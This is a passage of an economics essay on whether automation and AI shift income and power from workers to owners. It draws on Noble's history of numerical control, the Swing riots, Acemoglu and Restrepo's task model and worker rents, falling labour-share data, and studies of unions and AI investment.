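After the Second World War, American engineers developed two main ways to automate the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts. With record-playback, a machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, which it then repeated. With numerical control, a programmer worked out the movements from a drawing and coded them as numbers, usually on punched tape. Industry chose numerical control. In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble argued that managers and engineers had rejected equally promising methods because those methods left skilled workers in control.

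General Electric, which developed a record-playback system, had gone through the largest strike in its history in 1946. According to Noble's *Social Choice in Machine Design*, management regarded the system as defective precisely because it still required a machinist. Numerical control performed poorly at first and cost too much for small private firms, but it survived because the US military spent $62 million developing it between 1949 and 1959.

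Firms also had a sound technical reason to prefer numerical control. Record-playback can repeat only what a machinist has already done, whereas a program can guide a cutter along a curved surface, such as part of an aircraft wing, that nobody could cut accurately by hand. According to EBSCO's account of the technology, a firm could also switch products by changing the program, without having a machinist reset the machine. The same account lists greater control for management among the advantages. Managers would have chosen numerical control whether they wanted flexibility or power over machinists, so their choice alone is not evidence of either motive.

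A private firm that paid too much to control its workers would normally lose business to its rivals. The Air Force was not competing on price, so its money could keep an expensive method in use for years. But the Air Force wanted better aircraft, so its spending is weak evidence of what employers wanted.

In larger shops in the late 1960s, machinists often lost the programming work. Noble cites a survey by the sociologist Earl Lundgren, who found that office staff had taken over much of the planning that machinists used to do. Kuttner and Fallows later discussed the point in the New York Review of Books. Kuttner, who ran a tool and die company in Michigan, objected that the aerospace plants Noble had studied had less than 10% of the installed machines. Most were in small job shops, he wrote, where the machinist also planned the cut and therefore gained skill. Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's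 book, called it a mixture of "the masterful and the overstated".

Kuttner had a business interest in the technology, but his findings are compatible with Lundgren's. They describe different sizes of firm, and computers had become much cheaper in between. Noble pointed to Norway, where the law required employers to collaborate with workers when introducing computer-controlled tools. If managers can use the same kind of machine and either leave the programming with the machinist or take it away, the evidence about motive has to come from how they organised the work around it.

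By the 1970s, computerized machine tools were worth buying without military support. Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022), in *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, found that from 1970 to 2010 the industries more exposed to these tools raised output per worker and employed fewer production workers. Ordinary cost-cutting can explain why the tools spread in those decades, whatever managers at General Electric had wanted in the 1940s.

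### When the machines came first

In these three cases labour trouble came before the machine, but in the English countryside the machine came first. Farm labourers used to earn up to half of their winter income by beating grain out of its husks by hand. Horse-powered threshing machines raised output per worker about fivefold, and farmers bought more of them after 1810 as they became cheaper and more reliable. Between 1830 and 1832 labourers took part in more than 3,000 incidents of arson, machine-breaking and other unrest, known as the Swing riots.

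Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, located threshing machines using newspaper advertisements and farming surveys. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with machines and 13.6% of those without. This comparison could mislead, since farmers who feared a riot might have avoided buying a machine, so Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and, from 1830, more riots, although they had been no more prone to unrest before. The machines therefore probably caused riots.

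The size of the effect is less certain. A simple comparison associates each extra machine with about 0.4 more riots, while the method based on soil gives about 6.5. The average parish had 0.3 riots. Caprettini and Voth attribute part of the gap between the estimates to machines missing from their records. Only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines had advertisements mentioning one.

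The machines raised landowners' profits and reduced the share of income going to labour, so this case supports the distribution claim, but it offers little support for the motive claim. Farm labourers had hardly any unions to break, and the saving on threshing was reason enough to buy a machine. Fear of the labourers seems to have discouraged some farmers from buying machines, whereas a strike had encouraged McCormick to do so. A study that compares labour trouble with machinery across many places could therefore find a positive link, a negative one or none, even if employers everywhere considered their workers' power.

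The link between machines and riots also depended on whether labourers had alternatives. It was about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where they could look for other work. In early twentieth-century Sweden, new technology was even associated with more assertive workers. Strikes became more common in places that received electricity, but strikers were demanding better pay and conditions, according to an article by economic historians for the World Economic Forum (2019). The researchers wrote in the Australian Times that they had found no strike whose declared purpose was to protest against electrification.

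### How common was the motive?

Suppose employers bought 1,000 machines in some decade, 50 of them during a strike, and a historian studies ten of those 50. If letters show that nine of the ten employers wanted to break a union, the historian has shown that some employers had that motive. But the letters don't show why other employers bought the 950 machines when there was no strike. Statisticians call this a selection problem, and it affects much of the evidence on strikes and machines. For example, Kristine Bruland's 1982 study of industrial conflict as a source of invention examined three cases in which she already had reason to think conflict had mattered.

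Accounts from the time are also selective. Opponents of unions often warned workers that strikes would only bring in machines. One of them, Edward Tufnell, wrote in 1834 that a strike the year before had led to a wool-combing machine which "wholly superseded" the men, but thousands of people were still combing wool by hand in the 1840s.

Aurich and Dittmar partly avoided the selection problem by counting patents in 21 English industries every year from 1790 to 1849, whether or not there was a strike. They compared these counts with more than 500 strike reports in The Times. Each additional report was associated with 1.8% more patents in the same industry that year. In textiles after 1824, the figure was 4.2%, so ten extra reports in a year would be associated with roughly 50% more patents. The link became much weaker in other industries after 1824.

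The textile result held when Aurich and Dittmar took account of output in seven industries, and of both output and wages in four. These checks help rule out the possibility that strikes were simply more common in good years, when inventing also paid better. Patents also shifted towards tasks whose workers had not formed unions, as one would expect if employers wanted to depend less on unionised men.

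These results suggest that the mule was not an isolated case, at least in textiles. But they concern inventors, who may have expected strikes to raise wages and therefore demand for machines. Patents also do not show who bought the machines or why. To find out how often employers paid extra for machines that would weaken workers, researchers would need purchase records from firms with and without unions that faced similar wages and prices.

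## How does labour economics work out who gains from automation?

Labour economists usually assume that a firm gives each piece of work to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper, regardless of how the employer feels about unions. They then work out what happens to wages and output. Even on that assumption, some workers can lose more than everyone else gains.

### Output as a set of tasks

Producing anything takes many tasks. On a bank's enquiries line, someone or something has to answer the call, check who is calling, work out what they want, solve the problem and record the result. If an agent costs $40 an hour and handles ten calls an hour, each call costs $4, and a machine takes over when it can handle a call for less. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have spent much of the past decade extending this idea to a whole economy, an approach known as the task model. *Automation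 and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) gives a recent version.

Suppose an economy has ten tasks, each of which takes 10% of total spending. People do six of them and machines do four, so the labour share is 60%. In symbols,

*s* = 1 − *Γ*

where *s* is the labour share and *Γ* is the fraction of spending that goes on tasks machines do. If machines take over one more task, *Γ* rises from 0.4 to 0.5 and the labour share falls to 50%. The same number of people now have to find work in five tasks, which pushes their wages down. Economists call this the displacement effect.

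The fall is slightly smaller if the new machine is much cheaper than the people it replaces. Acemoglu and Restrepo treat tasks as complements, meaning the economy needs all of them and can't easily use more of one to make up for less of another. In their calculations, when a task becomes 10% cheaper, its use rises by only about 5%, so it takes up a smaller part of total spending. If the machine cuts the cost of the sixth task by 30%, the labour share falls to about 51% before wages adjust. The labour share therefore rises when machines get cheaper at tasks they already do, and falls only when they take over new ones. This is one reason why cheaper AI has no single predictable effect on the labour share.

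Automation also lowers costs, so customers buy more of the product or spend the savings on something else. Either way, demand grows for the tasks people still do. This productivity effect pushes wages up.

Technology can also create tasks. A bank that installs a voice bot needs people to write its scripts, check its answers and help the callers it confuses. If the economy with five human tasks and five machine tasks gains an eleventh that only people can do, and spending is split equally among all eleven, the labour share recovers from 50% to about 55%. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that new tasks roughly offset displacement in the United States in the four decades after 1947, but fell behind it in the three decades after 1987. The task model doesn't predict how many new tasks AI will create, so anyone who uses it to forecast wages has to assume a number.

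### When wages rise although the labour share falls

The average wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per hour:

*w* = *s* × *y*

If an hour of work produces $100 and the labour share is 60%, the average wage is $60. Suppose automation cuts the labour share to 54%. The average wage stays at about $60 if output per hour rises to $111, and increases if output per hour rises further. In general, wages rise when output per hour grows more than enough to offset the fall in the labour share.

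The United States has just had such a year. Output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The labour share was 1.6% lower, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED series *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). Together, these figures imply that hourly pay rose about 0.5% relative to the prices of what businesses produced. The Bureau adjusts pay for consumer prices instead, which rose about half a point less, so its measure of real hourly pay rose by 1.0%. The average worker could therefore buy slightly more with an hour's pay than a year before, even though workers' share of output had fallen to a record low.

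The productivity effect depends on how much money the machine saves. A machine that does a $40 job for $39 displaces the worker and adds almost nothing to output, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" automation. If the machine did the job for $4, it would displace the same worker but free $36 for spending on other things. Workers as a whole should therefore worry most about machines that barely save money.

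Who gains also depends on how easily AI can replace labour. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, Yango (2026) models an economy in which AI takes over some of people's work but makes the rest more valuable. Wages rise in this model unless AI can replace labour far more easily than standard estimates suggest. Those estimates describe economies in which AI did much less office work than it does now, so they may be too low.

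### Worker rents

So far we have assumed that displaced workers can find another job at the going wage for similar people, but many workers earn more than that. A worker rent is the part of a wage above what the worker could earn in the next best job. Unions and licensing rules can create rents, and so can employers who pay extra so that staff they can't easily watch will fear losing their jobs. Higher pay for a scarce skill isn't a rent, and neither is extra pay for dangerous work.

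Suppose a worker earns 30 and could earn 20 elsewhere, and a machine can do the same task for 25. The firm buys the machine and gains 5. The worker moves to the other job and loses 10. Together they are 5 worse off. The firm compared the machine with the wage of 30, but the worker's time was worth only 20 in its next best use, so the economy now spends 25 on a task it could have had done for 20.

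The result depends on the machine's price and on whether the wage can move:

| Case | Firm | Worker | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine costs 25 and the firm buys it | +5 | −10 | −5 |
| The machine costs 18 and the firm buys it | +12 | −10 | +2 |
| The machine costs 25 and the worker accepts a wage of 24 | +6 | −6 | 0 |

Automation is wasteful here only if the machine costs between 20 and 30. A machine that costs less than 20 benefits the economy as a whole, but the worker still loses 10.

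Rents also affect which jobs are automated first. If three equally able people do similar tasks for 20, 25 and 30, and a machine can do any of these tasks for 22, the firm automates the two better-paid jobs and keeps the person on 20. Acemoglu and Restrepo prove more generally that when machines are equally suited to jobs with high and low rents, firms automate the jobs with higher rents more often. The workers who held those jobs end up in ordinary ones and lose their rents. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this loss "rent dissipation".

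In the table's last row, a worker who takes a pay cut to 24 keeps a rent of 4, and the firm saves more than it would with the machine, so both should prefer the cut. Acemoglu and Restrepo accept that their result fails if employers and workers always strike such bargains. They assume that the premium is fixed, although their argument needs only that it doesn't adjust fully. Incomplete adjustment is plausible where a national union contract or a licensing board sets pay, or where the employer pays the premium to discourage slacking, since a worker on 24 might put in less effort. In other workplaces, employers may use the machine mainly as a threat. The worker then loses 6 and the employer gains 6 without installing the machine, so the transfer wouldn't show up in a count of machines.

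Employers with power over wages can also automate too much. If a firm is the only large employer in a town, it may have to raise everyone's pay to attract one more person. Hiring then costs more than the new worker's wage, so the firm can save money by using a machine even when the machine costs more than that wage.

For a group of similar workers who don't compete with other groups, Acemoglu and Restrepo's formula for the change in average pay comes to

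change in pay = (*g* − *δ*) / *λ* − *ρδ*

Here *g* is the growth in output from automation, *δ* is the fraction of the group's work that machines take over, *ρ* is how much more the lost jobs paid than the group's average, as a fraction of that average, and *λ* measures how easily the economy can substitute one task for another. Suppose machines take over 10% of a group's work, output grows by 1%, the lost jobs paid 35% more than the group's average, and *λ* is 0.5. The group's pay changes by (1 − 10) / 0.5 − 3.5, a fall of 21.5%. Dividing by *λ* doubles the effect of displacement, because wages have to drop a long way before demand for the remaining tasks rises much. A group that loses no work gains 2%.

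### Estimates for the United States

Acemoglu and Restrepo used this framework to estimate how much automation contributed to American inequality between 1980 and 2016. Nobody records which tasks machines have taken over, so they had to infer this. They compared changes in the labour share across 49 industries with three signs of automation: industrial robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery. Together these explained about half of the differences between industries, and they attributed that half to automation. They then divided the workforce into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and immigrant status, and assigned each group a portion of each industry's lost work according to how much of that industry's routine work the group had done in 1980.

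By this measure, groups in the middle and lower middle of the wage distribution lost 15% to 20% of their tasks, while those with postgraduate degrees lost few. After adjusting for education, sex and shifts between industries, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that a ten-percentage-point increase in task displacement was associated with a 20% fall in a group's relative wages.

To find out how much of this came from lost rents, they looked at pay within each group. Among men of the same age and schooling, for example, some earn an ordinary wage in a warehouse while others earn a premium in a car plant. If machines only reduced demand for these men, pay should fall by about the same proportion at every level. If machines also eliminated the premium jobs, pay should fall most among the better paid, except perhaps at the very top, where machines may be unable to do some of the jobs.

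For every ten points of displacement, wages fell by about 16% in the lower part of a group's pay range and by 25% to 30% between the 70th and 90th percentiles. At the very top, they fell by about as much as at the bottom. Acemoglu and Restrepo treated the 30th-percentile wage as the ordinary wage. With all their controls in place, it fell by 15.3%, and the loss of better-paid jobs took a further 3.7% off average pay, about a fifth of the total loss.

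High pay can also compensate for unpleasant work, in which case a worker who leaves loses less than the pay cut suggests. When Acemoglu and Restrepo adjusted wages for this, using a 1977 survey of working conditions, the extra loss shrank from 3.7% to 2.8%. They also found that exposed groups had moved out of jobs that seemed to carry rents, such as those that people seldom quit. On average, automation had displaced people from jobs that paid about 35% more than they could earn elsewhere.

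Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation explains 52% of the rise in wage inequality between groups since 1980, after allowing for displaced workers competing for other groups' jobs. Lower demand for the exposed groups' labour accounts for 42 percentage points of this, and lost rents account for the other 10. Cost savings from automation raised productivity by 3%, but the lost rents offset 60% to 90% of that gain, leaving 0.3% to 1.3% over 36 years.

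The estimate of wasted productivity is less certain than the estimates of pay because it depends heavily on how much machines save. Acemoglu and Restrepo set the average saving at 30%. For example, a worker might earn $100 in a job that pays 35% more than the $74 available elsewhere. If a machine does the job for 30% less, it saves $30 and the worker loses $26, which cancels 86% of the gain. The same loss cancels about half of the gain if the machine saves 50%, and about a third if it saves 80%. (These sums ignore effects on other workers.) Very cheap AI would therefore waste a smaller share of its benefits than the robots and office software of the past, but the displaced worker would lose just as much.

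Other assumptions limit how well the estimates apply to AI. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that firms automated only routine tasks, and that within an industry every group lost its routine tasks at the same rate. That fairly describes welding robots and payroll software, but AI now writes code and drafts legal documents. The method also assumes that robots, software and machinery are a good guide to what caused each industry's decline. If unions collapsed or imports surged in the industries that were buying machines, those changes caused some of the damage attributed to automation. Controls for manufacturing and for the growth and decline of industries reduce this problem but can't remove it.

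### Is the labour share too high?

In *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, and B.N. Kausik, an independent researcher, note that labour's share of American income fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. They argue that more automation would reduce the share further but raise average wages.

Autor and Kausik start from the formula *w* = *s* × *y*, which says that the hourly wage equals labour's share of income times output per hour. If the labour share were zero, wages would be zero. If it were 100%, the economy would be making little use of its machines, and output per hour would be low. The wage is highest at some share in between, and Autor and Kausik prove that in a competitive economy this share depends only on the amount of capital per hour of work. When the labour share is above that level, lowering it raises output per hour enough that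 wages rise.

They estimate that the actual share is above this level in the United States and in all 11 other rich countries they studied. In the United States, a 1% cut in the labour share (say, from 60% to 59.4%) would raise average wages by 2.4%. They credit the falling share with about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

In a competitive economy, as Autor and Kausik use the term, firms cannot hold prices above cost, workers earn what an extra hour of their work adds to output, and nobody earns a rent. They acknowledge that if market power or "rent extraction" has driven the labour share down, they would expect wages to fall with it. The worker whose pay falls from 30 to 20 shows how wages and the labour share can fall together even when the cause is a machine.

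Both papers conclude that automation has raised average pay in the past, so they disagree less than their titles suggest, but they differ over the amount. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, too, automation always raises average wages if nobody earns rents, although particular groups can lose. Even with rents, they estimate that automation raised total consumption by 0.45% to 1.95% between 1980 and 2016, and in their model average wages rise by the same proportion. American real hourly pay more than doubled between 1954 and 2019, so the 16% of that growth which the other paper attributes to automation is many times larger than Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate, even allowing for the longer period.

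Autor and Kausik's larger figure has a problem that would remain in a perfectly competitive economy. In the main part of their formula, a 1% cut in the labour share changes wages by

*s* × ln *k* − 1 per cent

where *k* is capital per hour of work and ln is the natural logarithm. With a labour share of 0.63 and, say, $200 of capital per hour, wages rise by 2.3%, close to their published result. But if *k* is in thousands of dollars, the same capital is 0.2 instead of 200, and the formula gives a fall of 2.0%. Nothing about the economy has changed. The formula implicitly assumes that methods with different labour shares would be equally productive with one unit of capital per hour, and it makes a great difference whether that unit is $1 or $1,000. The part of the formula that they estimated from American data makes only a small adjustment.

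The general point holds, since wages can rise while the labour share falls. The claim that the share is too high in all 12 countries is much less certain. Autor and Kausik also warn that a falling labour share increases inequality even when wages rise, because a minority owns most capital. They cite Norway, which invests its oil revenue in a public fund, as an example of how a country can spread income from capital more widely.

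### Why has the labour share fallen?

Labour's share of US nonfarm business output was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. It had been 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *a new low for american workers* (2026). At the economy's present size, the difference is about $2.7 trillion a year.

Some sources give lower figures from before the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its data back to 2021. The agency first put the labor share for the second quarter of 2026 at 52.9%, according to GDN Online, a Bahraini news site, and later at 52.8%, in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, still used 52.8% in a November speech, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). The agency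 plans another revision for December 8.

A broader measure gives an even lower share. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of all income in the American economy in the third quarter, and 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which they come to less than half, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). This measure leaves out what the self-employed earn from their work and, unlike the business figures, counts the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves as income. Such differences make it risky to compare levels across sources. Barr said the share had stayed between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until it began to fall in 2001, so his figures can't come from the series that stood at 67.8% in 1987. Autor and Kausik's wage estimates use another series, in which the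 American share fell by only 0.1% a year.

The main measures of labour's share of income have all fallen, but the decline began two decades before generative AI. Economists have several other explanations for it, and each implies that different groups gained.

Market power can reduce the labour share without automation. Suppose a product takes $6 of wages and $4 of equipment to make and sells for $10. If the seller's rivals disappear and it raises the price to $12, the labour share drops from 60% to 50%. Automation should raise what firms spend on equipment relative to output, whereas market power should raise pure profit, which is what remains after firms pay for both labour and capital. In *Declining Labor and Capital Shares* (2020), the economist Simcha Barkai found that both wages and capital costs had fallen relative to output, while pure profit had grown. This supports the market-power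 explanation, but the estimate of pure profit depends on the return investors are assumed to need, which nobody observes directly.

*The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), by Autor and other colleagues, offers another explanation, which is that labour's share can fall when large firms that spend less of their income on wages gain market share. If one very productive firm pays 40% of its income to workers and all the others in its industry pay 70%, the industry's labour share falls from 64% to 55% when that firm grows from a fifth of the industry to half, even though no firm has changed its technology or its pay. The firm might grow by offering customers a better deal, in which case they gain, or by keeping rivals out, in which case they may lose.

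GDN Online lists the shrinking reach and power of organised labour among the causes, along with globalisation. A weaker union affects rents differently from a machine. If the worker on 30 loses union protection and has to accept 22, the employer gains exactly the 8 that the worker loses, and the task is done the same way as before. This explanation best fits a struggle between classes, because income moves directly from one side to the other. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that in 2020 the economists Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers documented a decline in American worker rents without examining automation's part in it.

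International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) reports that economists disagree about how much of the decline in labour's share of income reflects changes in the way businesses record income. A dentist who owns a practice might take $300,000 as salary one year, and $100,000 as salary and $200,000 as profit the next. The measured labour share falls, even though the dentist does the same work for the same money.

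These explanations can all be partly true. National totals can't show how much each one contributes, and so far they show little about AI. Output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, faster than the 1.5% a year in the previous business cycle but no faster than the average since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Total hours worked rose slightly over the past year. If AI is now driving the labour share down through displacement, the share should be falling most in the industries that use AI most, and output per hour should be rising there.

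### Where the owners are in the model

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, nobody gets rich from automation. Firms buy machines at the cost of making them, and competition keeps the prices firms charge down to cost. If a firm saves 5 by replacing a worker paid 30, that saving soon passes to buyers. The only buyers are workers, who receive everything the economy produces beyond the cost of its machines. The labour share falls because more output goes into making machines, not because owners take a larger profit.

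The 52% figure therefore concerns inequality among workers. It is strong evidence that automation can harm large groups of them, but it doesn't test the distribution claim, which is about income moving to owners. The official labour-share figures are more direct evidence on that claim. American workers' share of income has fallen a long way since 2000, though we can't tell from these figures how much of the fall AI caused.

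The model gives a reason to be cautious about the motive claim. A firm that cares only about cost will target well-paid jobs, many of which pay well because of a union. An outside observer can't distinguish this from an attack on organised workers without comparing jobs that have equal labour costs.

These results don't depend on firms acting together as a class. Each firm decides alone, yet whole groups of workers can lose ground for decades, sometimes by more than everyone else gains. Such losses can look like the result of class conflict even when there is none. But Acemoglu and Restrepo assume, rather than test, that firms minimise costs. Their model therefore excludes employers like McCormick, who kept using moulding machines that cost more than the men they replaced, so its success in explaining wages is no evidence that such employers are rare.

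## Do firms adopt AI to gain power over their workers?

Some firms use digital tools to fight unions, and American companies have advertised for more AI specialists after bad press about how they treat staff. The claim that firms adopt AI to gain power over their workers requires that they would pay more for it than it saves on the jobs it replaces, and it is much less clear how many would. Workers' bargaining power affects a firm's choice in several ways, some of which discourage automation.

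### Wages and threats

Marx's rule that higher pay makes more machines worth buying has modern support. *People Versus Machines* (Lordan and Neumark, 2018) found that as American minimum wages rose between 1980 and 2015, low-skilled workers lost some of the jobs that machines could do. A shortage of workers can have a similar effect. *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2018) studied the 1964 end of a programme that had brought Mexican seasonal workers to American farms. Wages rose no faster in the states that had relied on these workers than elsewhere, partly because farmers turned to machines where suitable ones existed.

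Both studies concern technology older than today's AI, but New Labor Forum, a journal about the labour movement, describes the same pressure in recent years. It attributes employers' interest in AI partly to a tight labour market in which workers could get higher pay. In Liu's reading of Marx and in the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), displaced workers push wages down, which partly relieves this pressure.

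The threat of using a machine can also lower wages, even when the machine costs more than the worker. Suppose a worker produces goods worth $50 an hour and could earn $20 elsewhere. If the two sides can't agree on pay, the firm makes nothing from the job. Employing the worker therefore creates $30 an hour for them to share, and an even split gives a wage of $35. Now suppose a machine could do the job for $40 an hour. The worker is still cheaper, but the firm could make $10 an hour without them. That leaves only $20 to share, and an even split now gives a wage of $30.

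Leduc and Liu (2020), in *Robots or Workers?*, built this kind of threat into a model of the American economy. A firm with an unfilled job first finds out what it would cost to automate it. If the cost is low enough, the firm installs a robot. Otherwise it advertises for a worker, knowing it may be able to automate the job later. This option makes an unfilled job more valuable to the firm, so it can hold out for a lower wage. It also encourages firms to create more positions, so employment can grow quickly in a boom while wages hardly move.

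In Leduc and Liu's model, the ratio of vacancies to unemployed people fluctuates about 40 times as much as real wages, as it did in the United States between 1985 and 2018. Without automation, it fluctuates about nine times as much. The match with the US data is weaker evidence than it seems, because Leduc and Liu estimated the model on the same data. In the version published in 2024, they still argue that the threat of automation holds wages down, but fitting a model to past booms can't show that employers and workers actually bargain this way.

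Comparisons between groups of workers test this more directly. *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (Arnoud, 2019) found that the threat of automation lowered wages for Americans in more easily automated occupations, and that the effect was larger where unions were stronger. *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power* (Byambasuren, 2025) studied German manufacturers, whose workers receive on average 79 cents of each extra euro they bring in. Employers gained power over workers doing routine tasks where local industries were more exposed to robots, but this happened in parts of East Germany with weaker unions.

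A union can have both effects, so these results don't necessarily conflict. Its members often earn well above what they could get elsewhere, so they have more to lose when their jobs could be automated. But a strong union may also be able to stop the employer from automating those jobs. Arnoud's result could also be explained by demand for skills in easily automated occupations falling anyway.

The threat of automation can move income to owners even if no employer set out to weaken workers. The claim that firms seek power over their workers applies if a firm spends money to make the threat believable, perhaps by running a pilot of a system it doesn't expect to use. In the example of the $40 machine, the firm would gain from doing this as long as it cost less than $5 an hour per worker.

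### When a strong union deters investment

Once a firm has paid for equipment it can't easily resell, its workers can ask for more pay, because the firm would lose much of its investment if they walked out. A firm that expects this may decide not to invest. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

Presidente (2022), in *Institutions, Holdup and Automation*, considers a firm that can buy either ordinary equipment, which needs workers, or robots, which don't. In a simplified version of the model, the wage bill with ordinary equipment is

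*W* = *β*(*R* − (1 − *σ*)*K*)

where *R* is revenue, *K* is the cost of the equipment, *σ* is the fraction of that cost the firm would lose if production stopped, and *β* is the workers' bargaining power, from 0 to 1. Suppose the equipment costs $100,000, brings in $150,000 and has a resale value of $20,000, so *σ* is 0.8. Robots that could make the same goods cost $145,000.

| | Weak union (*β* = 0.3) | Strong union (*β* = 0.5) |
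|---|---|---|
| Wage bill with ordinary equipment | $39,000 | $65,000 |
| Profit with ordinary equipment | $11,000 | a loss of $15,000 |
| Profit with robots | $5,000 | $5,000 |

The firm with the weak union buys ordinary equipment and hires people, while the firm with the strong union buys robots. If robots cost $155,000, the firm with the strong union would buy nothing. A stronger union can lead to more automation or to less investment overall, depending on how good the available substitutes for workers are. In each case the firm chooses whatever earns it the most on those jobs, and it pays nothing extra to weaken its workers.

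Presidente tested the model on 18 industries in OECD countries between 1993 and 2015. He judged how hard equipment was to resell by how much of it American firms in each industry bought second-hand. In industries with hard-to-resell equipment, stronger labour rights, employee representation and union coverage were associated with roughly 0.2 to 0.4 more new robots per thousand workers. The share of workers in a union had no clear association with robot adoption. Presidente warns that the results aren't necessarily causal.

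In *Do More Powerful Unions Generate Better Pro-Worker Outcomes?*, a review from the market-oriented Mercatus Center, Palagashvili and Sharfuddin (2025) conclude that American unions have often raised pay at the expense of investment and productivity. The hold-up problem may be smaller for some uses of AI. A firm that rents a chatbot by the month can cancel the subscription, so a walkout puts little of its money at risk, whereas a firm that has spent years reorganising its data and retraining staff around a system has more to lose.

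Worker representatives can also make new technology more useful, for example by passing on what staff know or arranging training. *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023) used a 2019 survey of more than 20,000 European workplaces, of which 7% used robots and 45% used data analytics. Roughly a quarter had a union, works council or similar body, and these workplaces were 1.4 percentage points more likely than the rest to use robots and 3.8 points more likely to use data analytics.

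Firms that already plan to modernise might be more willing to accept a works council, so Belloc and colleagues also looked at Italy, where workers gain the right to set one up once a firm has more than 15 employees. Around that threshold, representation raised purchases of advanced digital tools by about 6 points. It had no clear effect on robot purchases or employment.

Belloc and colleagues also tested the claim that managers bought technology to weaken combative workers. If it were true, the link between worker representation and technology should come from workplaces with a history of strikes. They found no sign of this, and the link faded once they allowed for representatives' influence on training and the organisation of work. This is evidence against the motive claim for these technologies, but it is not conclusive, because a union that employers fear may never need to strike. An earlier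 version of Presidente's paper, which compared whole industries across countries, did find that robot adoption followed strikes.

Whether unionised firms use more or less AI is therefore weak evidence about motive. The better test is still to compare jobs with equal labour costs, including expected pay rises. Researchers would need purchase records, the quotes from AI suppliers that firms turned down, and the later pay of workers who kept their jobs.

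To tell whether firms adopt AI to gain power over their workers, researchers would need to know what each system does. Agnolin and Gonzalez Rostani, in *When Technology Manages*, distinguish technologies that displace workers, assist them or monitor them. But most of the firm-level studies listed in *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) record only whether a firm has adopted AI.

### Bad press, unions and AI investment

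The most direct evidence on AI comes from *Forced to Change?* (Li, Huang and Shi, 2025), which examines what American public companies did after the media exposed labour problems such as discrimination, unsafe conditions or unpaid wages. The study uses 18,759 yearly observations of companies from 2010 to 2018 and measures AI investment by the number of job advertisements that required AI skills. It compares each company with itself over time and controls for industry-wide changes in each year.

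Exposure made no difference to AI investment in the same year. Exposed companies' AI investment was about 15% higher after one year and 18% higher after two, according to the study's *Supplementary Online Appendices*. These companies did not increase their investment in other information technology, which makes it less likely that they were simply modernising. In the three years before exposure, their AI investment had followed the same trend as other companies'.

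The effect is small in absolute terms. By a separate measure based on employees' résumés, an exposed company gained about one extra AI-skilled employee in the second year. The effect is also less certain than the main estimates suggest, because the companies that attract bad press are much larger than the rest, and 33% of them have collective bargaining, compared with 11% of the others. When Li and colleagues reweighted the sample to make the two groups comparable, the effect fell to about 13%. With a different correction for which companies get exposed, it fell to about 9%. Both results were only weakly significant.

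Li and colleagues found that companies that invested in AI later employed less labour, so they conclude that the companies wanted it for automation, particularly of highly skilled work. These companies also attracted less bad press about labour issues. In the University of Miami's *Labor feeling the squeeze from AI's advance* (2025), Shi said that fixing workplace problems can be expensive, so in the long run firms try to replace the workers. But Shi also said that firms adopt AI because their rivals will if they don't.

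The study can't distinguish ordinary cost-cutting from an attempt to gain power over workers. A company may replace workers because their complaints make the job more expensive to fill. It may also do so to stop its remaining staff from complaining, which would give it more power over them. The drop in bad press is consistent with both explanations, since a company with fewer workers has fewer people who might complain.

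In *Labor Unions and AI Investment*, Park, Lee and colleagues studied how unionisation relates to AI investment at American public companies. They measured AI investment by the skills of each company's workforce and compared changes over several years to capture slow effects. Unionisation was associated with more cautious AI investment, especially where employees felt less secure in their jobs and AI was more likely to disrupt operations. An earlier version, *From Resistance to Collaboration*, stated that unionisation "constrains" AI investment. The later wording is better because companies whose workers unionise may differ from others in ways that also affect their AI plans.

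Park and colleagues also found that AI investment raised a company's value more when the company had a union, particularly if it involved employees in decisions and they were satisfied with their job security. The researchers suggest that unions make companies introduce AI more carefully. Another possible explanation is that unions block the worst projects. If a company is considering ten AI projects and its union stops the five least promising, the remaining five will have a higher average value than the original ten, even if the union does nothing to improve them.

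Labour trouble thus seems to raise AI investment in one study and lower it in the other. Scandals and unions both make labour more expensive. The most likely reason for the different results is that only a union gives workers a say in how the company responds, because it can demand consultation, delay a project or bargain over who keeps a job.

Li and colleagues' data are consistent with both findings. They included collective bargaining as a control and found that it had almost no effect on AI investment. However, the margin of error runs from about 8% less investment to 9% more, so they could easily have missed a modest restraining effect. Their data also end in 2018 and count companies that hired AI specialists, whereas many firms now buy AI from a supplier. Neither study shows that firms pay extra to weaken workers, though Li and colleagues show that conflict over labour can prompt AI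 investment.

### Monitoring and organising

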